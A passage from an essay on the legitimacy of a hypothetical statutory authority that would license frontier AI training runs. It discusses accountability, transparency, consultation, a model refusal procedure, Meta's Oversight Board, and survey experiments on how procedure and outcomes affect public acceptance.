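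That difference in timing makes an insulated but accountable authority less of a contradiction. Even if no minister could tell the seven members how to vote on a training run, a committee could make them explain the vote a month later. It is difficult to attach consequences without destroying their independence, because a legislature that could dismiss them over one vote would in effect be instructing them. Schmidt and Wood describe the European Central Bank's appearances before the European Parliament as thin accountability, because the bank need not act on legislators' concerns and the Parliament cannot impose sanctions.

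The authority would need several forums, each with a different hold on it.

| Forum | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Annual reports, and secret files in closed session | Criticise the members in public; propose changes to the statute |
| Appeal tribunal with security clearance | The whole file on one application | Cancel the decision and order a new one |
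| Public auditor | Any file, once the authority has decided | Report delay, waste or bias to the legislature |
| Researchers and journalists | Published reasons and statistics | Damage the members' reputations |

Only the tribunal could overturn a decision, and in most legal systems it is the losing party who appeals. A developer will appeal against a refusal but never against its own approval. The careful authority in the earlier example refuses about 12 applications in 100, so the other 88 decisions, including every wrongful approval, would never reach the tribunal.

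The statute could correct this by creating a public advocate with security clearance and a right to appeal approvals. The United States has a weaker version at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret and since 2015 has been able to call on outside lawyers to argue a different view. Those lawyers cannot appeal if the court rules for the government. The compute authority's advocate would need that right, plus a short deadline for using it, so that an approved developer did not wait months.

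### Transparency

Schmidt and Wood define transparency as making decisions public and giving citizens and their representatives access to information about how a body reaches them. However, most of the information in the authority's files would be information that someone has good reason to keep secret.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a developer could disclose before a run starts and considers whether the public or only a trusted government body should see each item. He points out that collecting this information would take companies little effort, because they already hold nearly all of it in order to plan a run. For most items he sets out the advantages and drawbacks of publication without deciding which are greater. The authority could divide the information as follows.

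| Subject | For the public | For the authority only |
|---|---|---|
| Size and timing | Operations to the nearest power of ten; the quarter in which the run should end | Exact figures and dates |
| Training data | Whether it includes biological sequences | The data itself |
| Expected abilities | Which risk thresholds the model may approach | The forecasts and the evidence for them |
| Security | Whether the authority finds it sufficient | The measures and their known weaknesses |
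| Testing | Who will test, for how long and for which dangers | Test questions, transcripts and methods |

Companies would object most to the first two rows. Exact figures for computing power and dates would reveal costs and release plans to rivals. Companies also treat their training data as a trade secret, although Belfield mentions an allegation that some of them are more afraid of copyright lawsuits than of competitors. There is less reason to hide the location of a run, since sites of this size are visible from space.

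The authority also cannot safely publish its tests and their results in full. If it published the questions, developers could train their models to answer them, and a transcript in which a model explained how to make a pathogen would be dangerous to release. So the public can learn that a model failed a test on biological weapons, but has to trust the authority's account of what the model did.

Secrecy can remove much of the evidence from a published review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still publish its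 overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That table is worth copying because it at least shows readers how much they cannot see. Anthropic's reason may also have been good, since a technique that speeds up research at one company could speed it up at all of them. But the company being assessed decided what readers could see. The authority should require developers to name the harm that publication would cause. Its staff should then decide what to withhold, and the tribunal should be able to overrule them.

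Publishing more would not always help. Schmidt and Wood note that the EU's growing number of online documents has often made it harder for citizens to find anything. A two-page, plain-language summary of each decision, always in the same format and place, would probably inform more people than the full file, heavily redacted.

### Inclusiveness and openness

Openness means that people outside a body can reach its officials, and inclusiveness means that the officials involve a balanced range of those people. A body can easily have one without the other. The authority would be open but not inclusive if it invited comments from everyone but only developers had the staff to write them.

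The authority would struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. It would need twelve of them to fill its seven seats, a tribunal of three, and the posts of advocate and deputy, before it hired any staff or outside assessors. Even researchers who have never worked for a developer often depend on one for access to models, so the authority would lose most of the knowledge it needs if it excluded everyone with ties. It could let experts with ties give evidence but not vote, and publish who has paid each of them in the past five years.

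Experience in the EU suggests that the wider public would also be hard to reach. Schmidt and Wood summarise a study by David Coen and Alexander Katsaitis, which found that think tanks dominated among the organisations that gave evidence at European Parliament hearings. They also summarise Sandra Kröger's finding that interest groups, especially those concerned with poverty and the environment, were often remote from the people they claimed to represent. *The Dilemmas of Pursuing ‘Throughput Legitimacy’ through Participatory Mechanisms* compares a consultation scheme that was mostly for show with one that came close to best practice. Both relied on private negotiation to keep the participants involved. A compute authority could always justify a private meeting by pointing to trade secrets, so it should publish a log of every contact with developers and campaigners, even when it cannot publish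 what they said.

Consultation also goes wrong when the body that runs it chooses the questions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, discuss Anthropic's recruitment of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Such exercises can be sincere, but they rarely extend to the early choices about what to build, and the company decides whether to follow the advice. Cohen and Suzor argue that people also need the means to challenge a decision, which requires the ability to organise, a separation between those who make decisions and those who review them, and information that does not come from the company. The authority could help people organise by paying the costs of groups that take part, as Canada's federal energy regulator does for some participants in its hearings.

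#### Consulting about something that keeps changing

Even a well-funded consultation takes time, and AI capabilities change quickly. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon of AI models on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts.

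Suppose the statute required a year of consultation before the authority could adopt or change its criteria. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold while people were still commenting. A model might be able to do 27 hours of work when the consultation opened, and its successors about 270 hours when it closed. Even during a 12-week consultation, the time horizon would grow by about 70%.

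The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which puts a year's growth between eight and thirteen times. But one plausible kind of error would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress, so a criterion such as "no model with a time horizon above 100 hours without extra safeguards" could take effect that much too early or too late without anyone knowing. A fixed number would also be a poor criterion because time horizon does not measure danger directly.

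The authority could reserve long consultations for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which dangers count, how much evidence a safety case needs, and whether doubt should count against the developer. Staff could replace individual tests at once, publish the change and take comments afterwards. Each new test would lapse after six months unless the members confirmed it. Members might make policy while claiming only to update a test, so anyone who suspected this should be able to ask the tribunal to decide whether a change was a new policy or an updated test.

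### A refusal, step by step

The staff might have doubts about the run of 3 × 10^26 operations discussed earlier, but the procedure starts long before the application, when the authority publishes its criteria. Developers of the models that the US government restricted in June 2026 had no published criteria to consult. Two of the criteria in this example are that the developer must be able to protect the finished model from theft, and that its tests must be good enough to detect a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

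The developer submits a complete application on day 1, and the authority publishes the size of the run and the quarter in which it should end. By day 45 the staff send the developer a notice of provisional refusal. The notice lists the criteria the plan seems to fail, the evidence the staff relied on, and what would change their minds. The developer has three weeks to reply. It might correct a factual mistake, offer stronger security, or agree to stop the run halfway for more tests. The seven members then hold a hearing, where the staff who wrote the notice argue for refusal and the developer argues against it. Those staff should not be in the room when the members deliberate, because they have already taken a position.

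The members vote by day 90. Suppose three vote yes, two vote no because they think the security is too weak, and two others vote no because they think the pathogen tests are too weak. The run fails by four votes to three. Yet five of the seven members think the security is good enough, and five think the tests are. The authority has therefore refused the run without any reason that most of its members accept. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

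A single agreed statement of reasons would hide this. The authority should instead publish the vote on each criterion and require every member who votes no or abstains to say which criterion the plan fails. The developer in this case would then learn that it needs to fix only one of the two problems, because either fix would win over two members and bring the votes in favor to five.

Within a week, the authority publishes a summary of its decision. The summary gives the vote, the grounds, the three dissenting members' strongest argument, and what the developer could change before applying again. It also lists what the authority has withheld and why, much as METR did, so readers know, for instance, that the full decision discusses six test results that the public cannot see.

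The developer has 14 days to appeal to a tribunal of judges with security clearance and a technical adviser. Most of the secrets in the file belong to the developer, so the tribunal can close the hearing to the public and to rivals while letting the developer hear everything. Some may belong to the state, such as intelligence that foreign spies have infiltrated one of the developer's suppliers. In immigration cases involving national security, Britain handles secret evidence by appointing special advocates, lawyers with clearance who see the evidence and argue for the person it is used against. Once they have seen it, they usually cannot discuss the case with that person, which makes the evidence much harder to answer.

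American courts have already required some of these steps in a national security case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls had been entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The ruling depended on Ralls already owning the projects. A developer asking for permission it has never held would have a weaker constitutional claim, so the statute should spell out the same rights.

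The tribunal's powers are harder to settle. If it could replace the members' view of the risk with its own, its three judges would in effect become the compute authority. If it could check only whether the authority had kept to its timetable, it would have to uphold unreasonable decisions made on time. A middle course would let it consider whether the evidence could reasonably support the stated grounds, and send the case back if not. The same seven members might then refuse again with better-written reasons, but they would have to give different grounds in public.

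If the tribunal took 45 days, the whole procedure would last about five months. By then, at METR's rate, time horizons would be about 2.6 times as long, and the developer might want to submit a different plan. A faster procedure would give less time to the outside groups, who know the file least and need the most time.

### Does good procedure just make experts look respectable?

Some political scientists distrust the concept of throughput legitimacy. Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, argues that it became popular because scholars now describe "governance" as a set of procedures, and throughput legitimacy supplies a standard for good ones. He thinks the concept has fuzzy borders and lends itself to "apologetic uses" when people apply it to unelected expert bodies as a standard designed for them. Schmidt and Wood quote him as doubting that popular anger at the EU, for example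 over migration or a stagnant economy, has much to do with procedure. On his view, an institution can meet every procedural standard without anyone asking whether it should have its power at all.

The procedure just described is open to this criticism. The developer can argue that its plan meets the criteria, and the advocate can argue that a plan the members approved does not. Neither can argue before the tribunal that the criteria put too low a value on human lives, or that the country should have no compute authority. The timetable has no step at which a citizen who holds either view could raise it. If the authority's press office answered that citizen by pointing to its careful hearings, it would be using procedure in the way Steffek describes.

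Schmidt and Wood reply that he asks too much of the concept. They write that throughput legitimacy was meant to add to good policy and public participation, not replace them. They also defend it as a tool for criticism. The studies by Kröger and by Coen and Katsaitis support this defense, because each uses a procedural standard to show that an EU consultation was less inclusive than it looked.

This answers the charge that throughput legitimacy is a useless concept, but not fully the charge that it is a convenient one, since Schmidt and Wood largely accept their critics' theoretical points. An authority can cite the standard in its own favour whatever scholars intend. The practical question is whether outsiders can tell a procedure that changes decisions from one that only makes them look legitimate.

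Observers could test whether the authority's hearings are fair by looking at how often it changes its mind. Suppose a fair authority would withdraw a quarter of its notices of provisional refusal after considering developers' replies. If the authority issued twelve notices and withdrew none, the chance of that under a fair procedure would be 0.75^12, or about 3%. A few years of notices could therefore be enough to detect sham hearings, while detecting a lax authority from the accident record would take decades. The count could mislead if staff settled doubtful cases privately and sent notices only in hopeless ones. A good record of informal contacts would then be more useful.

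### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has already tried to earn acceptance almost entirely through procedure. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of the company, then called Facebook, suggested a kind of "supreme court" for hard decisions about what people may post. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported on the charter the company published the following year, which let an independent board overrule him on such questions. The board began taking cases in 2020, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on Suzanne Nossel's experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

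Much of the Board's procedure resembles the model refusal. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board checks whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. The Board gives reasons in its published decisions and can speed up urgent cases. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but on broader policy the Board can only make recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta has to respond within 60 days, and that it implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board made between 2020 and 2025. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, calls the Board a model that regulators increasingly look to.

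By Bovens's test, Meta is accountable to the Board for individual posts, since it must explain itself and the Board can rule against it. On policy, the Board's main tool when Meta rejects its advice is public statements, so the consequences for Meta are mostly bad publicity. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and rely on Community Notes, which users write. The Board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily. By September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checkers there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board advised Meta to keep both. In October its co-chairs issued a statement on how Meta had handled the "No Kings" Instagram account and elections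 in Brazil and elsewhere.

Money is another limit. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back what it has put in, but it can decide how much to add. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it agreed to a further $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza welcomed this as a renewed commitment. Quartz reported that Meta had transferred only half of the new sum while talks continued about the Board's future, including whether it might work for other organisations. The invented authority would be less exposed, because applicants have to pay its fees.

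Nobody outside Meta authorised its Oversight Board. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri treats the Board as the leading example of a private company copying the forms of a court. He accepts that these forms make decisions less arbitrary and force a company to give reasons in public. But he argues that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship", because the forms can justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why Meta, or a board it created, should have that power over billions of people.

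Abiri distinguishes thin from thick legality. Thin legality is the form of law, with public and stable rules that officials apply consistently. Thick legality also requires that a political community write the rules, give reasons for them and be able to contest them. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which found that people in China regarded a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even if the policy was online censorship. This is good evidence for his view that legal form alone can win some acceptance. It also supports Steffek's worry, since few people outside China would say that legal form gave the censors the right to censor.

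The Oversight Board is an imperfect test of Abiri's argument, because people might care less about who authorised it than about its narrow powers or its dependence on Meta's money. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators certify independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms. Unlike the Board, these bodies have public authorisation, but their decisions do not bind the platforms. A compute authority created by statute would have both public authorisation and binding powers, so neither case shows how the public would regard it.

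Abiri's remedy, which he calls integration, is to have the rules made by institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or a regulator using public rulemaking. He would add scheduled revisions and a way for anyone to petition for a change and receive an answer. A compute authority would meet part of this from the start, because an elected legislature would have created it. But if a vague statute left the seven members to write the criteria themselves, the authority would fall back towards the Oversight Board's position, and the developer, the advocate and the tribunal would be arguing carefully about rules that no elected body had adopted.

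The legislature could avoid this by voting on the slow-changing criteria and reviewing them every two years or so, while leaving the tests to the staff. A citizen who thinks the criteria undervalue human lives could then take that argument to the legislature, though at the current rate measured by METR, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between reviews.

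## Can strength on one standard make up for weakness on another?

The invented authority would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy if fair hearings could make up for its weak mandate and for results nobody can yet judge.

Schmidt thinks input and output legitimacy can offset each other. People may accept having little say in a policy that works well, and wide participation may make a policy legitimate even if it works badly. Throughput is different because even the best procedure can't make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but incompetent, corrupt or biased procedure damages whatever legitimacy a body gets from the other two. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured what the Commission had achieved, including its work on enlarging the EU, and gave opponents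 another reason to call the EU undemocratic.

A made-up scoring rule makes the claim more precise. Suppose a body can earn up to 10 points for input and up to 10 for output, and people accept it if the total is at least 10. It loses points for bad procedure but earns none for good procedure. A central bank with 3 for input and 8 for output passes with 11. Publishing its minutes leaves it at 11, but if its governor turns out to have traded on inside information, it might lose 4 points and fail. The compute authority might also have 3 for input, but nobody would know whether its output deserved an 8 or a 4, so its total could be 11 or 7. Holding more hearings would not settle whether it passes, because good procedure earns no points.

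Schmidt's claim that input and output can trade off is mostly about how citizens see the EU, so surveys can test it. It is harder to accept as a claim about the right to decide, since someone who enters your house without permission and repairs the boiler has done good work but had no right to be there.

Schmidt has since allowed an exception for emergencies. *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics* (Schmidt, 2024) studies Europe's response to Covid-19, when governments closed borders and locked people down with little parliamentary oversight. Drawing on work by Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, she accepts that good results may make up for reduced participation and procedure as long as the reductions last no longer than the emergency. She concludes that most governments justified their actions successfully, though she relies on the course of events and leaders' speeches and does not measure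 what citizens believed. The exception might cover an urgent order to pause a training run, but not a rule giving seven people power over every frontier run for eight years.

### The euro crisis

Before the euro, a government in a recession could let its currency fall, and its central bank could cut interest rates. Countries that joined gave up both. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets one rate for all of them. In the early 2000s that rate was too low for Spain and Ireland, where cheap credit fed housing booms, and too high for Germany, which was in a slump. When the crisis came, Greece could not devalue, so it had to cut wages and public spending instead.

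Scharpf had once based the EU's legitimacy on its output, but from 2011 he argued that monetary union had weakened both input and output legitimacy. National governments had lost the tools they needed to produce good results. Those that then needed rescue loans also lost much of their freedom to respond to voters, because the lenders set the conditions.

Greece illustrates both losses. The International Monetary Fund, one of the lenders, expected Greek unemployment of 15% in 2012, but it reached about 25%. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. Eight days later their government agreed to terms at least as strict.

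This is consistent with Schmidt's claim, because she never said that weak input could survive without good output. But it shows how quickly output can stop making up for weak input. While the euro area was growing, few voters worried that the ECB was unelected. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people who tended to trust the EU fell from 57% in 2007 to 31% in 2013. Trust in national governments fell too, so part of the drop was probably a reaction to the recession and not to how the EU was governed.

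The lenders won little credit in Athens for following procedure, though they could point to signed agreements and votes in the Greek parliament. Schmidt warns about officials who assume that following the rules makes up for bad results.

The ECB's best moment was also disputed. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell. Many Spaniards and Italians could see this as a success by an unelected body, but thousands of Germans joined a case before their Constitutional Court arguing that the bank had exceeded its powers. Likewise, if an authority refused a training run, people in one country might credit it with preventing a disaster while people in another accused it of overreach.

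### An underground line and the people who build it

A single crisis changes many things at once, so it can't show how much each standard matters, whereas an experiment can vary one thing at a time. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance* (2018), surveyed 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between invented options whose features the researchers varied at random.

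The options were commissions to plan a new underground line. Members might be directly elected, delegates of local governments or independent experts. A commission might publish everything or only its final decisions, and might finish close to its budget or well over it. It might decide by majority or unanimously, and might or might not need local governments' approval. Each person chose between two commissions three times and was told to ignore whether they wanted the line.

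Performance mattered most when people chose between commissions. In *Why it's not just about the outcome*, their summary of the results, Strebel and his co-authors report that people were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission with an overrun of 0–10% than one with an overrun of 20–30%. People also preferred elected members to experts or local delegates, and openness to secrecy, but by smaller margins.

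That supports half of Schmidt's claim. If good performance is worth more than having elected members, a competent expert commission can be more attractive than an elected one that overspends. The other half is less well supported. Openness made a commission more attractive whatever its overrun, so it could make up for slightly worse performance. But the experiment had no neutral commission to compare with, so it can't show whether openness made commissions more attractive or secrecy made them less so, and Schmidt's claim allows for the second possibility.

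Strebel and his colleagues also tested the older idea of "stealth democracy", the argument by the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse that people care little about procedure as long as things go well. If that were right, elected members and openness should have mattered more when a commission was far over budget, but they didn't.

Who sat on the commission mattered somewhat more when it could act without further approval, but the effect of openness did not grow in the same way. The seven members of the compute authority would decide without a minister's approval, so the public would probably object more to their being unelected than if they only gave advice. This is another argument for having experts publish a finding and a politician decide.

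Respondents also read each commission's overrun as a plain fact, and the compute authority would have no such figure to show them.

### Getting the decision you wanted

Building an underground line on budget is good performance whether or not you wanted the line. Most people judging a decision on a training run will also care whether it went their way. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues call this outcome favourability in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016). It differs from output legitimacy because a decision can solve a problem and still disappoint someone. Wanting a particular decision isn't always selfish, since people may want it on principle.

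The researchers ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, participants read a vignette, a short description of an imagined situation, such as a local ban on religious symbols in schools. Each vignette included the decision and whether citizens, politicians or expert officials had made it. In the other nine experiments, the researchers gave each school class an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. After about 20 minutes of discussion, each class decided by a randomly assigned procedure.

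In an experiment with 312 adults recruited from travellers at Gothenburg's main station, getting the decision they wanted raised people's willingness to accept it about four times as much as having citizens decide by referendum instead of experts. All the variables ran from 0 to 1. The referendum raised people's rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.285, and each full point of fairness raised acceptance by 0.378, which gives a gain of 0.108. A tiny negative direct effect reduces the total to 0.097. Getting the decision they wanted raised acceptance by 0.323 directly. It also raised the fairness rating by 0.196, which adds another 0.074 to acceptance, for a total of 0.397.

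People who dislike a decision tend to think the procedure was unfair. Asking people after a controversial refusal whether the authority had treated everyone fairly would therefore be misleading, because many who answered no would be objecting to the refusal itself.

A later experiment on a representative sample of 1,001 Swedish adults concerned a local ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.416. Having a referendum instead of a council vote raised it by 0.024, too little to distinguish from zero.

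Whether experts or elected politicians made a decision rarely affected people's willingness to accept it. People preferred elected members in the underground experiment, but Strebel and colleagues asked which body they would choose, while Esaiasson and colleagues asked whether they would accept a decision that a body had already made. People may want elected members and still obey experts about as readily. If that holds for AI, the invented authority would lose more support over its weak mandate while a legislature was debating whether to create it than after each vote on a training run.

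#### Hearings and bias

Two of the classroom experiments come closer to the authority's procedure. In one, experts decided how to spend the money, and only some classes could discuss it first. Discussion made the experts' procedure seem fairer but raised acceptance by only 0.015, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the other, the class voted, and in some classes the experimenters took the losing side and forced a second vote. A neutral procedure raised acceptance by 0.135 compared with this biased one, more than half the effect of getting the preferred decision.

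This is roughly the pattern Schmidt's claim predicts. Adding a hearing achieved little, while obvious bias did real damage. But the two experiments were small, with 118 and 210 students, and other features of the procedure made little difference. In several experiments, people were no less accepting of representatives chosen by lottery or elected on a low turnout.

### International bodies

An authority created by treaty would have even weaker links to voters. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some read one favourable statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated their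 confidence in that organisation from 0 to 10.

| Quality in the statement | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy in member countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Openness | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say for all countries | 0.26 |

The three statements about procedure raised confidence by an average of 0.38, nearly as much as the 0.43 for the three about performance. This is the best evidence here against a strict reading of Schmidt's claim. Unlike the underground experiment, this one had a neutral control group, and praise for procedure raised confidence above that group's level. But Dellmuth and colleagues never told participants that a body had failed, so they did not test whether openness can make up for failure.

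The effects also varied by subject. Every quality except an equal say raised confidence in the fund, but only openness and good effects on democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on security. No statement had a statistically significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change. Like AI risk, climate change is global and uncertain, and it takes a long time to tell whether policy is working. An international compute body might therefore gain very little confidence by publicising its good qualities, though the group for each subject was small enough that the study could have missed modest effects.

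Survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom on cross-border air pollution come closer to testing the trade-off. They varied both how countries reached an agreement and what it would achieve. Promising better results hardly changed how people judged the process, but people were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor. This can be read as support for Schmidt's point that bad procedure makes everything else worse, but it also suggests that a good process makes people somewhat more tolerant of weak results, which she denies.

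Changes to a body's procedures might attract wide support even when its existence does not. *Reform preferences and the conflict over Europe* uses conjoint experiments with 12,000 people in six EU states. It largely confirms that supporters and opponents of European integration both favour reforms that improve the EU's input, output and throughput, but disagree about shifting power between governments and the EU. Similarly, people might agree that the holder of a compute veto should publish its reasons, but they would presumably still disagree about creating the veto, because that would shift power.

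### Letting an AI system decide

By the time such an authority existed, its staff would probably use AI systems to read applications. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran an early test of how people react to AI in public decisions. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about the EU's annual budget. Politicians decided the budget in one version, an AI system decided it alone in another, and politicians passed a budget the system had proposed in the third. The budget was the same in all three versions.

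People gave the AI system acting alone the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it scored about half a point lower than politicians on input, and about a third of a point lower on both procedure and acceptance of the decision. People also thought its budget was less likely to achieve the EU's goals, though it was identical to the politicians' budget. When politicians had the final say over the AI's proposal, the arrangement scored lower than politicians alone only on input.

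These findings complicate any trade between standards, because they show that people do not judge each one separately. Who made a decision affects how good its results look. If an authority hopes good results will make up for a weak mandate, the weak mandate might make people doubt those results.

The experiment is old, and its participants were volunteers, 59% of them with higher education. None had used a modern chatbot, and people who now rely on AI at work might react differently. The experiment also did not measure how people would rate human experts. If the finding still holds, the seven members could use AI to examine applications as long as they clearly made the decision themselves.

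### Whom people want to decide about AI

The most directly relevant recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

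Aiming at safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, 12 percentage points. Because people had to choose one proposal from each pair, proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. On average, people rated even the less popular versions on the favourable side of the scale, which suggests that many would accept any serious regulator rather than have none.

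Preferences varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. People in five countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national ones, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. A treaty on training runs would need the Chinese and American governments most, and neither would face much public pressure to sign one.

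The survey also suggests a possible problem with who would sit on an authority. People with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs gave less priority to safety over innovation than everyone else, though they were more in favour of government control. Nearly everyone qualified to be a member would come from this group. Seven such members might judge every file honestly and still accept more risk than the public wants, which is a reason for the legislature to set the limit on risk.

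Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between "government authorities" and "technology firms", not between independent experts and elected politicians, and they did not ask about training runs. An authority that the government can't instruct doesn't fit neatly under either label. A regulator also can't infer from a general preference for safety how many safe runs the public would give up to stop a dangerous one. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, so it may also change with events.

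### What a vignette can and cannot show

Random assignment makes these experiments good at identifying causes, because if two groups differ only in the text they read, the text explains any systematic difference in their answers. But reading that an authority has refused an application is very different from losing billions of dollars because of the refusal.

The Swedish experiments allow a rough comparison of imagined and real decisions, because some vignettes described the same choice between a party and a charity that other classes faced with real money. Getting the decision they wanted raised students' acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53 in the two experiments where they only imagined the choice, and by 0.18, 0.26 and 0.16 in the three matching experiments with real money. Across all 27 experiments, the average effect was 0.39 in the vignettes and 0.21 in the classrooms. People may overestimate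 how much they will resent losing, or the discussion with classmates may have made losing easier to accept. For this choice, procedure had little effect in either setting.

The sums involved were small, about $14 for each student, but stakes that small may be realistic for most of the public. If a refused run would have been worth $10 billion to Americans, the loss would be about $30 each, and few would notice it. The developer, its investors and people hoping for a drug that the model might have found would lose far more. They are the ones who would hire lawyers, lobby the legislature or move the run abroad, but no survey of the general public includes enough of them to measure their reaction.

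Procedure may matter even less to people who care strongly about the outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in Switzerland and the United States by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. They also cite the psychologist Linda Skitka's finding that people with strong moral convictions about an outcome care little about how fair the procedure was. Many campaigners on both sides of the AI debate have such convictions. However, most research that finds large effects of fair treatment concerns decisions about one person or firm, such as whether to grant a building permit. The public sees a refusal to approve a training run as a policy decision, but for the developer it is more like being denied a permit. A full hearing might therefore make the developer more willing to accept a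 refusal than the Swedish results suggest, unless the money at stake cancels this out.

Vignettes also reduce a long argument to a single sentence. Dellmuth and colleagues think this makes the measured effects too small, since in real life people would hear the same message many times. But people would also hear the opposite message, for example from a developer who repeatedly called the authority incompetent after it refused to approve a training run.

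### Predicting the reaction to a refusal

Suppose the invented authority refuses the run of 3 × 10^26 operations after the full procedure, and people who wanted a refusal score 0.80 on the scale of willingness to accept it. People who wanted an approval would score 0.39 lower, at 0.41, based on the Swedish vignettes, or 0.21 lower, at 0.59, based on the classroom experiments. The table uses the classroom figure, because real money was at stake, and subtracts 0.14, the amount by which biased procedure lowered acceptance in the second-vote experiment. Adding the effects is reasonable because Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedure mattered more to losers than to winners.

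| | Neutral procedure | Biased procedure |
|---|---|---|
| People who wanted the refusal | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| People who wanted an approval | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The starting score is a guess and the other figures come from Swedish students, so only the pattern is informative. People who agree with the authority would accept its decision with little persuasion. People who disagree would be less willing to, and the hearing would barely raise their acceptance, since the comparable experiment found a gain of 0.015. They would also tend to call the hearing unfair, however careful it was. If an investigation then found that a member had favoured one side, acceptance would fall in both groups.

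Approving a training run would disappoint the people who would have welcomed a refusal. Given the general preference for safety, an approval would probably disappoint more people than a refusal would, at least until the model proved useful. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedure might still build trust over many decisions, but each of their experiments covered only one.

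## What happens after a decision that is disputed but never shown to be wrong?

Trust built up over many decisions matters most when an institution makes one that people hate. David Easton distinguished two kinds of support in his 1965 account of politics as a system, which also supplied some of the vocabulary of input and output. He defended the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what the people in office are doing. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, which makes people willing to accept decisions they dislike. Someone who thinks the judges got a case badly wrong but would oppose abolishing the court has low specific support and high diffuse support.

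Diffuse support comes largely from upbringing and long experience. Gibson (2024) explains in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* that Americans learn allegiance to the Supreme Court early in life and that the Court's symbols reinforce it. Children would not learn about a new compute authority at school. Its successes would mostly be accidents that didn't happen, so experience would add to its support very slowly.

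The authority could gain some support from people's belief in the rule of law. In Gibson's 2023 survey, that belief predicted support for the Supreme Court better than anything else he measured, and people who hold it might also support any body created by statute. But they would have less reason to do so if a developer persuaded them that the authority had broken its own rules.

### The Supreme Court after *Dobbs*

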